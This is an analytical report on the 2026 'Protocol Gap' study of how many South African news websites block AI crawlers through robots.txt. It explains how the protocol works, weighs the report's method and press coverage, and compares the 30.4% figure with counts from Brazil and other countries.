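# How South African news websites respond to AI crawlers: the 2026 "Protocol Gap" report and the evidence around it

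## How websites tell AI crawlers to stay out

The main finding of "The Protocol Gap: South Africa" is that 30.4% of 263 South African news websites instruct at least one AI crawler to stay out, and that most of those sites belong to large, well-resourced publishers. The International Fund for Public Interest Media released the report on 1 September 2026 with the Journalism Relay Project and the Media Leadership Think Tank, which is based at the Gordon Institute of Business Science (GIBS).

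An AI crawler is an automated program that fetches web pages for an AI company. The company may use the pages to train its models or to answer questions put to its chatbot. *‘Extraction without compensation’* (Davis, 2026), the Daily Maverick's account of the report, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and ByteDance among the companies that run such programs. Publishers give crawlers instructions in robots.txt, a small text file that anyone can open in a browser. The 30.4% figure comes from examining those files.

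### From request to page

A crawler that follows the rules requests a file called robots.txt from the site's server before it fetches any article. The file is always at the top level of the site, and its name is always in lower case. The crawler looks in the file for its own name, or user agent. The company that runs the crawler chooses this name and should also include it in the identification the crawler sends with each request, so that a publisher can match a visitor in the server's logs to a rule in the file. If the crawler finds rules under its name, it compares the address of each page it is due to fetch with the paths in those rules, and fetches the page only if the rules allow it. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) sets out this procedure in a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which agrees technical standards for the internet.

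Under the standard, a crawler may use a stored copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a refusal that a publisher adds on Monday morning may have no effect until Tuesday.

### A short file, line by line

Suppose a publisher wants readers to find its articles through Google Search and does not want OpenAI or Google to train models on them. Six lines are enough:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

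User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Each pair of lines forms a group, with a name followed by a rule that applies to that name. The first group allows Googlebot, the crawler behind Google Search, to visit the whole site. A rule covers every address that begins with the path it contains, and every path on a site begins with a slash, so a slash alone covers everything. The second group blocks GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training material, from the whole site. The third does the same for Google-Extended, the name sites use to tell Google that they refuse some AI uses. The last two groups are explicit blocks, which are rules that name an AI crawler, or in Google's case an AI use, and disallow it.

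A publisher can also block a crawler from only part of a site. `Disallow: /opinion/` would keep GPTBot out of the opinion pages but let it crawl the rest. Adding `Allow: /press/` beneath `Disallow: /` would block everything except the press pages, because the longer path takes precedence. Capitalization should matter in a path, though it doesn't in a crawler's name, so a rule for `/Opinion/` would miss pages under `/opinion/`.

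Under the standard, no rules in the example file apply to a crawler it does not name, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, so that crawler may fetch every page. The publisher has refused OpenAI's training crawler and some of Google's AI uses but left the site open to every other AI company, including any that launches a crawler later.

To reach crawlers it cannot name, a publisher can add a group headed `User-agent: *`, which applies to every crawler without a group of its own. A publisher that puts `Disallow: /` in this group tells all those crawlers to stay out, including those of rival search engines, which few news sites could want. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group, which is why the example starts with two lines for Googlebot. Those lines currently have no effect, because Googlebot could crawl the whole site without them. If the publisher added `Disallow: /` under the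 asterisk, they would be the only lines keeping the site open to Google Search.

When the server answers that robots.txt does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the request fails because of a server error, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, although after a long outage (Koster and colleagues give 30 days as an example) it may proceed as if the file did not exist. Because access is the ordinary default, robots.txt is an opt-out, meaning that others may use content unless its owner refuses.

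### Search, training and retrieval

The name in a rule matters because companies send crawlers for different purposes, and a refusal has different consequences for each.

Search crawlers, which predate AI crawlers, collect pages so that a search engine can list them and send readers to them. Google's documentation lists Googlebot as the crawler for Google Search and a separate name, Googlebot-News, that publishers can use to set preferences for Google News. A publisher that blocks Googlebot gives up Google's search traffic, which hardly any news business would choose to do.

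A training crawler collects text that a company uses to build its models. According to OpenAI's documentation, a site that refuses the company's training crawler, GPTBot, signals that OpenAI should not train its foundation models on the site's content. Training crawlers bring publishers no visitors, so a publisher that refuses one sees little immediate loss.

Retrieval crawlers fetch or index pages so that a chatbot or AI search tool can use them in an answer, possibly with a link. OpenAI's retrieval crawler is OAI-SearchBot. Sites that opt out of it are left out of ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear there as navigational links. The settings for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot are independent, so a publisher can opt out of training and stay in ChatGPT search. If a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes.

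OpenAI uses a fourth name, ChatGPT-User, when ChatGPT opens a page to answer a user's request. OpenAI does not count these visits as automatic crawling and warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to them. ChatGPT could therefore still open a publisher's articles one at a time, even if the publisher disallows all of OpenAI's crawlers by name in robots.txt.

### Google-Extended is only a name

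The third group in the example looks like the second but works differently. GPTBot is a program that visits websites, while Google-Extended is only a name for use in robots.txt, which Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation calls a "product token". Googlebot and Google's other crawlers fetch the pages. Temso's *Google-Extended*, an entry in a commercial directory of crawlers, adds that the name never appears in server logs.

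A publisher that disallows GPTBot is asking OpenAI's crawler not to collect its pages. If it allows Googlebot but disallows Google-Extended, it lets Google collect the pages but asks Google to limit how it uses them. The publisher cannot tell from its own traffic records whether Google has complied.

The limit covers two uses, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026). The first is training future versions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The second is grounding, in which Google gives a model material from its search index while the model writes an answer, both in the Gemini apps and on Vertex AI, a Google service for developers. Google's crawler documentation describes no way to refuse training but allow grounding, so publishers have to accept or refuse both, and refusing makes them less visible in Gemini's answers. OpenAI lets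 publishers decide on training and retrieval separately.

Blocking Google-Extended does not affect whether a site appears in Google Search. It also does not affect AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the ordinary results, because they are part of Search. Many large publishers use the combination in the example. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis of 70 large publishers by the consultancy FT Strategies, found that all 70 allowed Googlebot at least some access and 33 fully blocked Google-Extended.

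### A voluntary protocol from 1994

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994, when the crawlers that troubled website owners were those that indexed the web. The 2022 standard, which Koster wrote with three co-authors from Google, still uses search engines as its example of who runs crawlers. The problem it describes is that owners may find it inconvenient if crawlers visit every page. The design does not cover what a company does with a page after fetching it. AI companies later introduced their own names that publishers could list in robots.txt to opt out. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* dates the first of these options to 2023, from OpenAI on 7 August and from Google on 28 September.

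The standard often uses the word "MUST", but only to define what a crawler has to do to conform, and conforming is voluntary. Crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which, according to the introduction, "are not a form of access authorization". Koster and colleagues advise owners who need to control access to use a security measure such as a password, and point out that listing a path in robots.txt reveals it to anyone who reads the file. According to Davis, the Protocol Gap report also stresses that the file is not legally binding and cannot physically keep a crawler out. Some crawlers ignore it, so a publisher that wants to enforce a refusal has to use active blocking, in which the server or network withholds the pages.

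Another weakness is that publishers have to find each AI company's crawler names, add them and watch for new ones. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to recognise a single shared rule for refusing AI training. A publisher would add an ordinary robots.txt group under the name `__usage_ai-training`, with `Disallow: /` beneath it. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the proposal to the IETF the same day.

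Sasson explains that an asterisk group never counts as a refusal under the new name, so a site that already turns away all crawlers would still have stated no preference about training. The new group also does not stop a crawler from visiting. Much like Google-Extended, it concerns only how the page is used afterwards. Google plans to treat the new group as a refusal of Google-Extended, including for grounding, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended.

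None of the three companies had implemented the signal when Sasson wrote on 1 November. Google is aiming for early 2027 and Microsoft for 1 February 2027. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* and is keeping its existing controls in force. *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) includes Anthropic among the companies making the pledge, but as of 30 October Sasson had found no announcement from Anthropic beyond Kelley's remark that support across its services would take time. The IETF's broader effort, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), was still a draft in September. For now, a publisher that wants to refuse AI crawlers through robots.txt has to name each one, as South African publishers did when the Protocol Gap researchers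 examined their sites in May 2026.

### The South African news market

Those publishers vary enormously in size. The Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2025) describes a market of public and commercial broadcasters working in several languages, a small number of publishing groups with roots in print, and a few successful digital-born outlets. The SABC, the public broadcaster, expected to lose R590 million in the year to March 2025. Media24, one of the print groups, publishes News24, the country's largest news site, and began shutting print titles in 2024. The Daily Maverick, probably the best-known digital-born outlet, made the first cuts in its history in December 2024, worth around 15% of its operating costs. Publishers in this market are "well-resourced" only in relative terms. The Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2026) reports that the Mail & Guardian, a nationally known title, planned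 to cut 12 of its 25 permanent newsroom staff.

Most of the 263 sites are community papers, vernacular titles (those in local languages), independents and other small outlets, according to Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate*, a chart built on the report's figures. Some are technically ambitious. The Pondoland Times, a community newspaper, for example, uses AI in its advertising and editorial production. But money is scarce. In 2025 the Association of Independent Publishers and Google set up a fund of R114 million (about $6.3 million) over three years for small, independent local news publishers. By June 2026 the fund had given a first R10.7 million to 23 digital projects, an average of about R465,000 ($28,000) each.

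## What the South African report counted and found

Two of the three organisations behind the Protocol Gap report have sided with news publishers in dealings with technology companies. One is the Media Leadership Think Tank, which Michael Markovitz directs at GIBS, a business school in Johannesburg. In 2023 a conference at the school adopted principles on fair compensation between journalism and technology companies. That November the think tank joined six press and civil society bodies in SANEF's *Joint Submission by the South African National Editors’ Forum* (2023) to the country's Competition Commission. The commission had recently begun its Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry (the competition inquiry), which examined how digital platforms affect South African news media and ended in November 2025.

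The other is the International Fund for Public Interest Media (IFPIM). IFPIM and the think tank ran a conference in Johannesburg in September 2025, which IFPIM sponsored with Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. According to the conference report, GIBS's *Tech and Journalism in the Global South* (2025), IFPIM also supports an alliance between South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia on journalism and technology. Markovitz warned the conference against relying too heavily on philanthropy, or on the goodwill of companies with a history of anti-competitive behaviour, and argued for policy and regulation.

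Davis does not say who paid for the Protocol Gap report, and Daily Maverick's chart lists no funder. IFPIM may have paid for it, since it helped pay for the conference.

A low blocking rate suits the makers' argument, because governments have a stronger reason to make AI companies ask for permission or pay if most publishers never use the opt-out. The makers' views could hardly have distorted the count, because robots.txt files are public and anyone with the same list of sites and crawlers could repeat the count. Their views are more likely to show in the wording around the figures. The headline of GIBS's own notice, Bizcommunity's *New report*, describes most South African news sites as "still exposed to AI scraping". That wording implies that a robots.txt rule would protect them, but such a rule cannot keep a crawler out.

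The main press coverage of the report is not entirely independent of the people who produced it. AllAfrica's *Why Investing in Africa's Media Leadership Is the Best Way* mentions that Markovitz leads a GIBS training programme for media executives with Styli Charalambous, the chief executive of Daily Maverick. Daily Maverick published both Davis's article and the chart, and as a news publisher it has its own interest in what AI companies pay. None of this is a reason to doubt the report's percentages.

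### What counted as a block

In May 2026 the researchers read the robots.txt files of the 263 sites and recorded whether each one explicitly blocked at least one AI crawler. They had a December 2025 baseline for comparison. A site that blocked only GPTBot counted the same as one that blocked every AI crawler the researchers looked for.

The word "explicitly" matters because many robots.txt files close a few paths, such as login pages, to all crawlers, including AI crawlers. FT Strategies examined 70 large publishers and found that 66 restricted at least one AI crawler at least partly, but only 60 had a restriction aimed at particular crawlers. It gave both figures because a general exclusion may just be routine site administration. The stricter definition is better for counting decisions about AI.

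The press accounts also leave out several other details of the study. Davis does not say how the researchers chose the 263 sites, which crawlers they looked for, which ones publishers blocked most, or whether they counted rules that block only part of a site. The choice of sites could affect the results considerably. A list of press association members would probably include more established outlets than a list compiled by searching the web, and so would probably show more blocking.

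The closest evidence comes from an earlier report on Brazil in the same series, which used the same "at least one" measure. According to Commbox's *The Protocol Gap*, the Brazilian sites that had rules mainly targeted crawlers from OpenAI, Common Crawl, Google, ByteDance, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Huawei. Common Crawl is a nonprofit, and AI developers have used its archive of web pages as training data. South African publishers may well have focused on the same companies, but the Brazilian list does not show that they did.

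A short list of well-known crawlers would probably have missed few South African sites that block. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, checked publishers' sites worldwide against a list of 63 user agents. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* shows that 250 of 509 sites (49.1%) block at least one of them. Common Crawl's CCBot is blocked most often, by 41.3% of sites, so a check for CCBot alone would have found about 210 of the 250 blocking sites.

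A long list can overcount the sites that block AI. The IPTC's list includes the Internet Archive's crawlers and several marketing tools, so a site that blocks only an archive might be counted as blocking AI. The IPTC also tests whether each crawler may fetch the top level of a site, so a site that blocks all crawlers is counted even if it names none. Such sites seem to be rare, since only 3.1% block Feedfetcher-Google, an obscure crawler that a blanket block would normally cover. If South African publishers are similar, the "explicit" requirement leaves out very few sites that block all crawlers.

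### From percentages to websites

Davis reports that 74.1% of the sites had a robots.txt file and that 30.4% explicitly blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 29.7% in December 2025. The May percentages divide the 263 sites into three groups.

| Position in May 2026 | Sites (approx.) | Share of the 263 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a robots.txt file that blocks at least one AI crawler | 80 | 30.4% |
| Has a robots.txt file with no such block | 115 | 43.7% |
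| Has no robots.txt file | 68 | 25.9% |

About 195 sites have a file, and about 41% of those use it to block an AI crawler.

Of the 183 sites without a block, 68 have no robots.txt file and so give no instructions to any crawler, including those of search engines. The other 115 (63%) already have the file and would need only two more lines to refuse GPTBot, so missing files explain a minority of the gap. If all 68 sites created a file and blocked at the same rate as the sites that already have one, the national blocking rate would rise to about 41%, and most sites would still have no rule against any AI crawler.

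The share of sites that block AI crawlers has barely changed since December. A share of 29.7% is 78 of 263 sites, so if the researchers examined the same sites both times, the rise is two sites. That could be a net figure, with several publishers adding rules while others removed theirs, or one company could have changed the settings on two of its titles. Daily Maverick accurately describes a shift of 0.7 percentage points in six months, but two sites are too few to call a trend.

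How precisely the 30.4% figure describes South African news sites in general depends on how the list of 263 sites was compiled. If it includes every news site in the country, there is no sampling error. If it is a random sample from a much larger number, the 95% margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 36%. If the researchers put the list together by hand, the figure describes only those 263 sites.

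### The claim about large publishers

The report found that large publishers do most of the blocking. According to Daily Maverick's chart, the ability to block belongs "overwhelmingly" to large, well-resourced publishers, while smaller outlets "remain almost entirely exposed". Neither the chart nor Davis's article gives numbers for this or defines "large", so the claim, as reported in the press, rests on the report's description of its data.

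The totals limit the possible breakdown. Smaller outlets make up most of the 263 sites, so they have at least 132 and large publishers have at most 131. Suppose "almost entirely exposed" means that no more than one in ten small sites blocks an AI crawler. If there are 132 small sites, at most 13 of them block, so at least 67 of the 80 blocking sites belong to large publishers, or about half of the large publishers' sites. If there are 200 small sites, large publishers have only 63, so at least 17 small sites must block even if every large publisher's site does.

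On the same assumption, large publishers must have at least 60 of the 263 sites, because with fewer the total could not reach 80. The market has few publishing groups, so some of them presumably own many of the sites counted.

Caxton told the competition inquiry that it had more than 50 news websites serving local communities (*Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry*, 2023). It is unclear whether those sites are among the 263 counted. If 50 of them are, and Caxton manages their robots.txt files centrally, a single decision could change the national blocking rate by about 19 percentage points. The 80 sites that block may therefore represent far fewer than 80 decisions, and the same applies to the 183 that do not.

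Group ownership also makes it harder to sort the sites by size. A Caxton site that covers one suburb serves a small community, but its owner has a large printing business and over a hundred local newspapers. The site would count as large if the researchers classified sites by owner, and small if they classified them by audience. The market has 50 or more such sites, so the choice could noticeably widen or narrow the gap between large and small sites.

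Some summaries of the report go further than its figures support. Bizcommunity's summary line describes "robots.txt use" as concentrated among the largest publishers, which is hard to reconcile with the totals if taken literally. About 195 sites have the file and at most 131 sites belong to large publishers, so at least 64 smaller sites must have one too. The line makes sense only if it refers to using the file against AI crawlers. *Two-Thirds of South African News Sites Take No Action Against AI Scraping* (Whitehead, 2026) says in its headline that the sites that block are "the ones that can afford to". That may explain the pattern, but a count of robots.txt files doesn't measure publishers' budgets, and the rules are free to add.

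If the pattern is as strong as the Protocol Gap report describes, the 30.4% figure understates how much of the country's journalism is on sites that refuse AI crawlers. Each site counts once, so News24 has the same weight as a community paper with one reporter. A count weighted by readers or by articles published would be higher. The journalism on sites without a refusal would be disproportionately local and more often in languages other than English.

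### How much one block means

A site counts as blocking if it refuses at least one AI crawler, even if it admits all the rest. Evidence from other countries suggests that most blocking publishers refuse many more than one. Of the 250 blocking sites in the IPTC data, only 37 refuse five user agents or fewer, while 123 refuse 21 or more, which is at least a third of the list. Of the sites that refuse GPTBot, 86% also refuse Anthropic's ClaudeBot. If South African publishers followed the same pattern, about 12 of the 80 blocking sites would refuse five crawlers or fewer and about 39 would refuse 21 or more. They may not follow it, particularly if some of them wrote their rules in 2023 and have not reviewed them since.

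BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 14% of top news sites blocked all the AI crawlers it checked and 18% blocked none, which leaves 68% that blocked only some. Every site that blocked at least one crawler would fall in the same column of the South African count, whether it blocked one or all of them.

Many publishers evidently want to stay out of AI training data while remaining available to AI search tools. In the IPTC sample, 38.1% of sites refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 20.0% refuse OAI-SearchBot, its retrieval crawler. The figures for Anthropic's equivalents are 37.5% for ClaudeBot and 19.3% for Claude-SearchBot. The gap was smaller among the top news sites that BuzzStream examined, where 79% blocked training crawlers and 71% blocked retrieval crawlers. The South African percentage, as the press reported it, does not separate the two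 kinds of crawler, so it does not show how many of the 80 sites have also refused to appear in chatbots' answers.

If Google-Extended was on the researchers' list, a site that refused only that name would count as blocking an AI crawler, even though no crawler would stay away as a result. In the IPTC sample, 29.9% of sites refuse Google-Extended, though most of them probably refuse other names too.

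### Refusals outside robots.txt

A count of robots.txt files also leaves out whatever a publisher does elsewhere, most importantly active blocking, which some publishers get without writing any rule themselves. Commbox notes that Cloudflare, which provides security and network services to websites, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default. A small newspaper that uses such a service could be turning AI crawlers away and still be counted among the 183, because its robots.txt file doesn't mention them.

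There are no figures for how many of the 263 sites have such defences. The closest evidence is *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) by Zyte, a company that sells web scraping services, which profiles 1,111 South African websites of all kinds. It found that 93.2% had a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a site, 20.8% had a dedicated anti-bot system, and 12.6% limited how many requests a visitor could make in a given time. A firewall does not necessarily block AI crawlers, and a bank or a shop has different reasons from a newspaper for installing one. But if the anti-bot figure held for news sites, dozens of the 263 would have a technical way to block crawlers, and the "Protocol Gap" report could be counting some of those as open.

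A yes-or-no measure would also miss a publisher becoming much stricter. The American publisher People Inc. went from blocking roughly 2,100 user agents to over 30,000 when it switched from listing the bots it refused to listing the ones it allowed, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. The Protocol Gap measure would count a publisher that had already named one AI crawler in its robots.txt file as one blocking site both before and after such a change.

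Paywalls and licences also make robots.txt files harder to interpret. A site with no AI rule may keep most of its articles behind a subscription, where an ordinary crawler cannot read them. Another may allow a company's crawler because the company has paid for access, and FT Strategies points out that robots.txt files do not show commercial agreements. A publisher can also block a crawler in the hope of letting it in later for a fee. Alphonse Hardel, who leads the content licensing business at Reuters, told Digiday that robots.txt strengthens the message that a company wanting the content should come and talk.

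Publishers can also signal a refusal in other machine-readable ways, such as labels inside image files or tags on individual pages. The IPTC recommends thirteen techniques in all. Leaving these out is probably a less serious omission, because publishers that use the newer signals tend to use robots.txt too. For example, publishers can use a file called tdmrep.json to reserve their rights over text and data mining. Nine sites in the IPTC sample had this file, and eight of them also blocked at least one crawler in robots.txt. The sample is small, but it suggests that counting the newer signals would add few publishers to the South African total.

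For these reasons, Whitehead overstates the result by writing that nearly seven in ten sites "take no specific action" against AI crawlers. The researchers established only that nearly seven in ten have no robots.txt rule that names an AI crawler.

### Choice or oversight

The file does not show why a rule is missing. An editor who has never heard of GPTBot can end up with the same file as one who fears losing readers from Google. The competition inquiry's provisional report gave several reasons why most South African media had not blocked AI crawlers, including lack of awareness and dependence on search traffic, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025).

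Some publishers leave their sites open because they want AI companies to use them. FT Strategies describes openness as one of four strategies among large publishers, and associates it with those that rely on reach and want to be as visible as possible in search and AI answers. A publisher with that strategy would not see the lack of a block as a gap in its protection. It would also be a mistake to assume that every block is deliberate, since some may come from a template or a hosting company's default settings without the editor knowing.

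Robots.txt can sometimes show whether a publisher left its site open to AI crawlers by choice or by oversight. A publisher that welcomes GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, can add a group for it with the rule `Allow: /`. The rule has no effect on a site that is already open, but it shows that someone considered the question. Davis does not count such rules among the 115 South African sites that have a robots.txt file and block no AI crawler.

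## How the South African figure compares with other counts

Daily Maverick's chart puts South Africa's blocking rate at more than four times Brazil's and at "barely half" the rate that the Reuters Institute recorded among leading publishers in the Global North in 2023. Both comparisons are based on counts of robots.txt files, but the counts cover different crawlers, years and kinds of site. Any one of these differences can change a percentage by as much as the gap between two countries.

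### Brazil, counted two ways

The count most comparable to the South African figure is in the Brazilian report from the same series. According to Commbox, 7.2% of Brazilian news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in November 2025. The South African baseline for December 2025 was 29.7%, which is 4.1 times as high, so Daily Maverick's arithmetic is correct.

In Brazil 75% of news sites had a robots.txt file, almost exactly the same share as in South Africa, so missing files do not explain the difference. Fewer than one in ten of the Brazilian sites with a file used it to refuse an AI crawler, compared with about four in ten in South Africa.

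The choice of sites may explain much more. If small outlets block less than large ones, a list with more small outlets gives a lower rate, even if publishers of the same size behave alike in both countries. Checks of Brazil's biggest news sites suggest how large this effect can be. At the end of 2023 the Reuters Institute examined the 15 most-used online news sources in each of ten countries, including Brazil. The lowest rate of blocking OpenAI was 20%, in Mexico and Poland, so at least four of Brazil's 15 sites (27%) must have blocked it. That autumn the journalist Marina Adami also checked Brazil's top five sites for the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*. UOL and Record News blocked GPTBot, while Globo News, O Globo and Jovem Pan News left their sites open to OpenAI.

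At least 27% of Brazil's leading news sites refused OpenAI in 2023, but only 7.2% of Brazilian news sites in general refused any AI crawler two years later. Sites probably didn't change their minds, because the Reuters Institute saw no site in any of the ten countries withdraw a refusal during 2023, and blocking rates elsewhere kept rising. Most of the gap must come from which sites the researchers counted. Comparing South Africa's 30.4% with the rate for Brazil's top 15 might therefore suggest that the two countries were about level.

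Surveys of other kinds of websites also show little difference between the two countries. Davison (2026), in *The Open Web is now the ‘Controlled Web’*, describes Zyte's worldwide survey as a study of the most-visited landing pages. Its national editions cover 1,111 sites each. Zyte found that 15.8% of sites in South Africa name AI crawlers in their robots.txt rules, compared with 14.3% in Brazil. In South Africa, 14.4% block them. If South African website owners were generally much more alert to AI crawlers than Brazilian ones, the shares of sites that name the crawlers should be further apart.

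News sites are a small part of these samples. Most South African industries are represented by ten sites each, so airlines and wine sellers count as much as mass media. South African news sites block at about twice the rate of the country's popular sites in general, as one would expect of businesses that sell text. Worldwide, Zyte found that 64% of newspaper sites block at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 12.7% of all sites.

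That order is reversed in Brazil, where the share of news sites that block AI crawlers is about half the share of popular sites that name them. The most likely reason is that the Brazilian researchers counted many news sites far smaller than any in Zyte's sample.

### From the largest sites to the smaller ones

The Reuters Institute drew the sample for its ten-country count from its own 2023 survey of news use. The countries were Brazil, Denmark, Germany, India, Mexico, Norway, Poland, Spain, the UK and the US. The institute read archived copies of each site's robots.txt file for every available day of 2023. It counted a site as blocking OpenAI if the file disallowed GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all crawlers, and as blocking Google's AI if the file disallowed Google-Extended or all crawlers.

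By the end of that year, 48% of the sites were blocking OpenAI and 24% were blocking Google's AI. The OpenAI figure ranged from 20% in Mexico and Poland to 79% in the US. Among sites with roots in print, 57% blocked OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters' sites and 31% of digital-born outlets. Audience size made little difference to blocking OpenAI in this sample. Google's AI was blocked by 32% of the sites that reached at least a fifth of the public and 22% of those that reached less than a tenth. Even the smallest sites in the sample were among the 15 most used in their country, so the count doesn't cover community papers.

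A wider count from about the same time gives a lower rate for American sites. The journalist Ben Welsh was checking 1,156 news publishers every day, about three-quarters of them American, and the Reuters Institute noted that around 50% of the 1,156 blocked OpenAI. Even if every site that blocked OpenAI had been American, the American rate on his list would have been about 67%, below the 79% among the 15 most-used sites.

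More recent counts also find higher rates in samples of big publishers. BuzzStream took the 50 news sites with the most traffic in the UK and the 50 with the most in the US, removed duplicates, and found that 79% refused at least one of six training crawlers. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that result in January. FT Strategies chose 70 publishers from large news organisations and from those involved in public discussions about AI licensing or crawler access. It read their files in July 2026 and found that 57 of the 70 completely blocked at least one AI crawler.

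Broader samples give lower rates. In the IPTC's worldwide count, 49.1% of sites block AI crawlers. The count includes the BBC and The New York Times, but also outlets in Gabon, Tajikistan and Suriname (IPTC, *All sites*). *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) covers 3,299 sites with working homepages that are rated as reputable by Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources for bias and accuracy. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% barred at least one of 63 AI user agents from the whole site.

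| Count | Sites examined | Date | Refuse at least one AI crawler | Refuse GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African report | 263 news sites | May 2026 | 30.4% | – |
| Brazilian report | Brazilian news sites | Nov. 2025 | 7.2% | – |
| Reuters Institute | 15 most-used news sources in each of ten countries | End of 2023 | – | 48% (any OpenAI crawler) |
| BuzzStream | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | Reported Jan. 2026 | 79% (training crawlers) | 62% |
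| FT Strategies | 70 large or prominent publishers | July 2026 | 86% (81% for the whole site) | 56% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 3,179 reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | 60.0% | 53% |
| IPTC | 509 news sites worldwide | 2026 | 49.1% | 38.1% |
| Zyte | 1,111 popular South African sites of all kinds | 2026 | 14.4% | 12.0% |

The South African report's place in this table depends heavily on which sites it sampled. More than half of its 263 sites are small outlets, which BuzzStream and FT Strategies deliberately left out. Without a separate rate for the largest South African publishers, nobody can tell whether they are more or less likely to block AI crawlers than their British or American counterparts.

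### One crawler or any of them

The last two columns of the table differ by 2 to 30 percentage points. In the four news counts that have both figures, the share of sites refusing GPTBot is between 65% and 88% of the share refusing any AI crawler. If the same held in South Africa, between 20% and 27% of the country's news sites would refuse GPTBot. Zyte's figures for popular South African sites suggest about 25%, in the upper part of that range.

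Which country has the highest blocking rate can depend on the crawler. In the Reuters Institute's count, the US had the highest rate for OpenAI, but Germany had the highest for Google, at 60%. BuzzStream found that British and American sites blocked training crawlers in general at similar rates (77% and 81%), but American sites were twice as likely to block Google-Extended (58% against 29%).

Counts also differ in how they treat sites that refuse all crawlers without naming any. The Reuters Institute counts these sites as blocking AI crawlers. Some publishers in Mexico and Poland therefore appear to have blocked Google's AI before Google offered a way to refuse it, when they had long refused all crawlers. The South African researchers counted only explicit blocks.

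In Zyte's worldwide survey, 12.7% of sites refuse AI crawlers by name. Zyte classifies a further 27.2% as blocking all bots, and counting those sites too would bring the total to about 40%. However, Zyte's South African profile puts only 2.9% of sites in a similar category, so the 27.2% may include sites that block bots from only some of their pages.

A count of sites that refuse AI crawlers by name could also miss publishers that list only the bots they allow, as Digiday reported that Reuters and Time now do. If such a publisher's robots.txt disallows all other bots with an asterisk rule and refuses no AI crawler by name, the count would no longer include the site, even though its rules have become stricter.

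The comparison also depends on which sites are counted. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that 60.0% of reputable sites with a robots.txt file refuse an AI crawler, while the South African 30.4% is a share of all sites. Of all 3,299 working reputable sites in their study, 1,908 (57.8%) refuse an AI crawler, and the South African rate is 53% as high. Among sites with a file, the South African rate is 41%, which is 68% as high as the 60.0% for reputable sites. About 96% of the reputable sites had a robots.txt file, against 74.1% of the South African sites, so missing files account for part of this gap. They explain none of the gap with Brazil.

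Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues were mainly interested in the contrast with misinformation sites. They examined 710 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as sources of misinformation, and only 9.1% of those with a robots.txt file refused an AI crawler. Popularity alone did not explain the difference. They suggest that misinformation sites may lack the awareness, technical capacity or wish to restrict access. Among all working sites in the group, the share was 6.7%, close to the 7.2% for Brazilian news sites, so a low blocking rate is a poor guide to the quality of a country's journalism.

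### Which figure is "barely half"?

Daily Maverick gives no number for the Global North, only a reference to the Reuters Institute and the year 2023. The institute's overall figure of 48% does not fit the comparison, because 30.4% is 63% of that. The 48% figure also covers ten countries, including Brazil, India and Mexico, so it is not a figure for the Global North.

Two other figures in the same factsheet would make the phrase roughly true. The South African rate of 30.4% is 51% of Germany's 60%, and 53% of the 57% for sites with roots in print, though that group includes print titles from all ten countries. The South African rate would have looked much lower against the American figure of 79%, at 38% of that figure.

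Daily Maverick may instead have calculated an average for the northern countries. The factsheet's text allows a rough check. The institute had December data for 149 sites, because the Washington Post's were missing, so the 48% that were blocking is about 72 sites. Three of Mexico's 15 sites (20%) were blocking, and Brazil and India were both above 20%, so they had at least four each. That leaves at most 61 blocking sites among the 104 in the seven northern countries, or 59%. South Africa's rate is 52% of that. If more Brazilian or Indian sites were blocking, the northern average was lower and South Africa's rate was closer to it. "Barely half" therefore fits only the highest northern average that the data allow, and "between half and two thirds" would be safer.

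The larger problem is that the report compares a 2026 list of mostly small South African outlets with the 15 most-used news sources in each northern country in 2023. Including small outlets lowers the South African rate, but using 2023 figures also makes the northern rate lower than a current one would be. The South African rate is only 38% of the rate BuzzStream reported in January 2026 for leading UK and US sites.

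Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues offer a better basis for the claim, because their sample is recent and goes well beyond the biggest publishers. Their figure, 53%, is also about half. But Media Bias/Fact Check concentrates on English-language outlets and could only rate sites it knew of, so its list probably omits many of South Africa's community and vernacular titles.

### Blocking rates since 2023

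Most of the rise in blocking abroad came within months of the first opt-outs. Using archived files, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 23% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI introduced GPTBot. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and rose to nearly 60% over the next 16 months.

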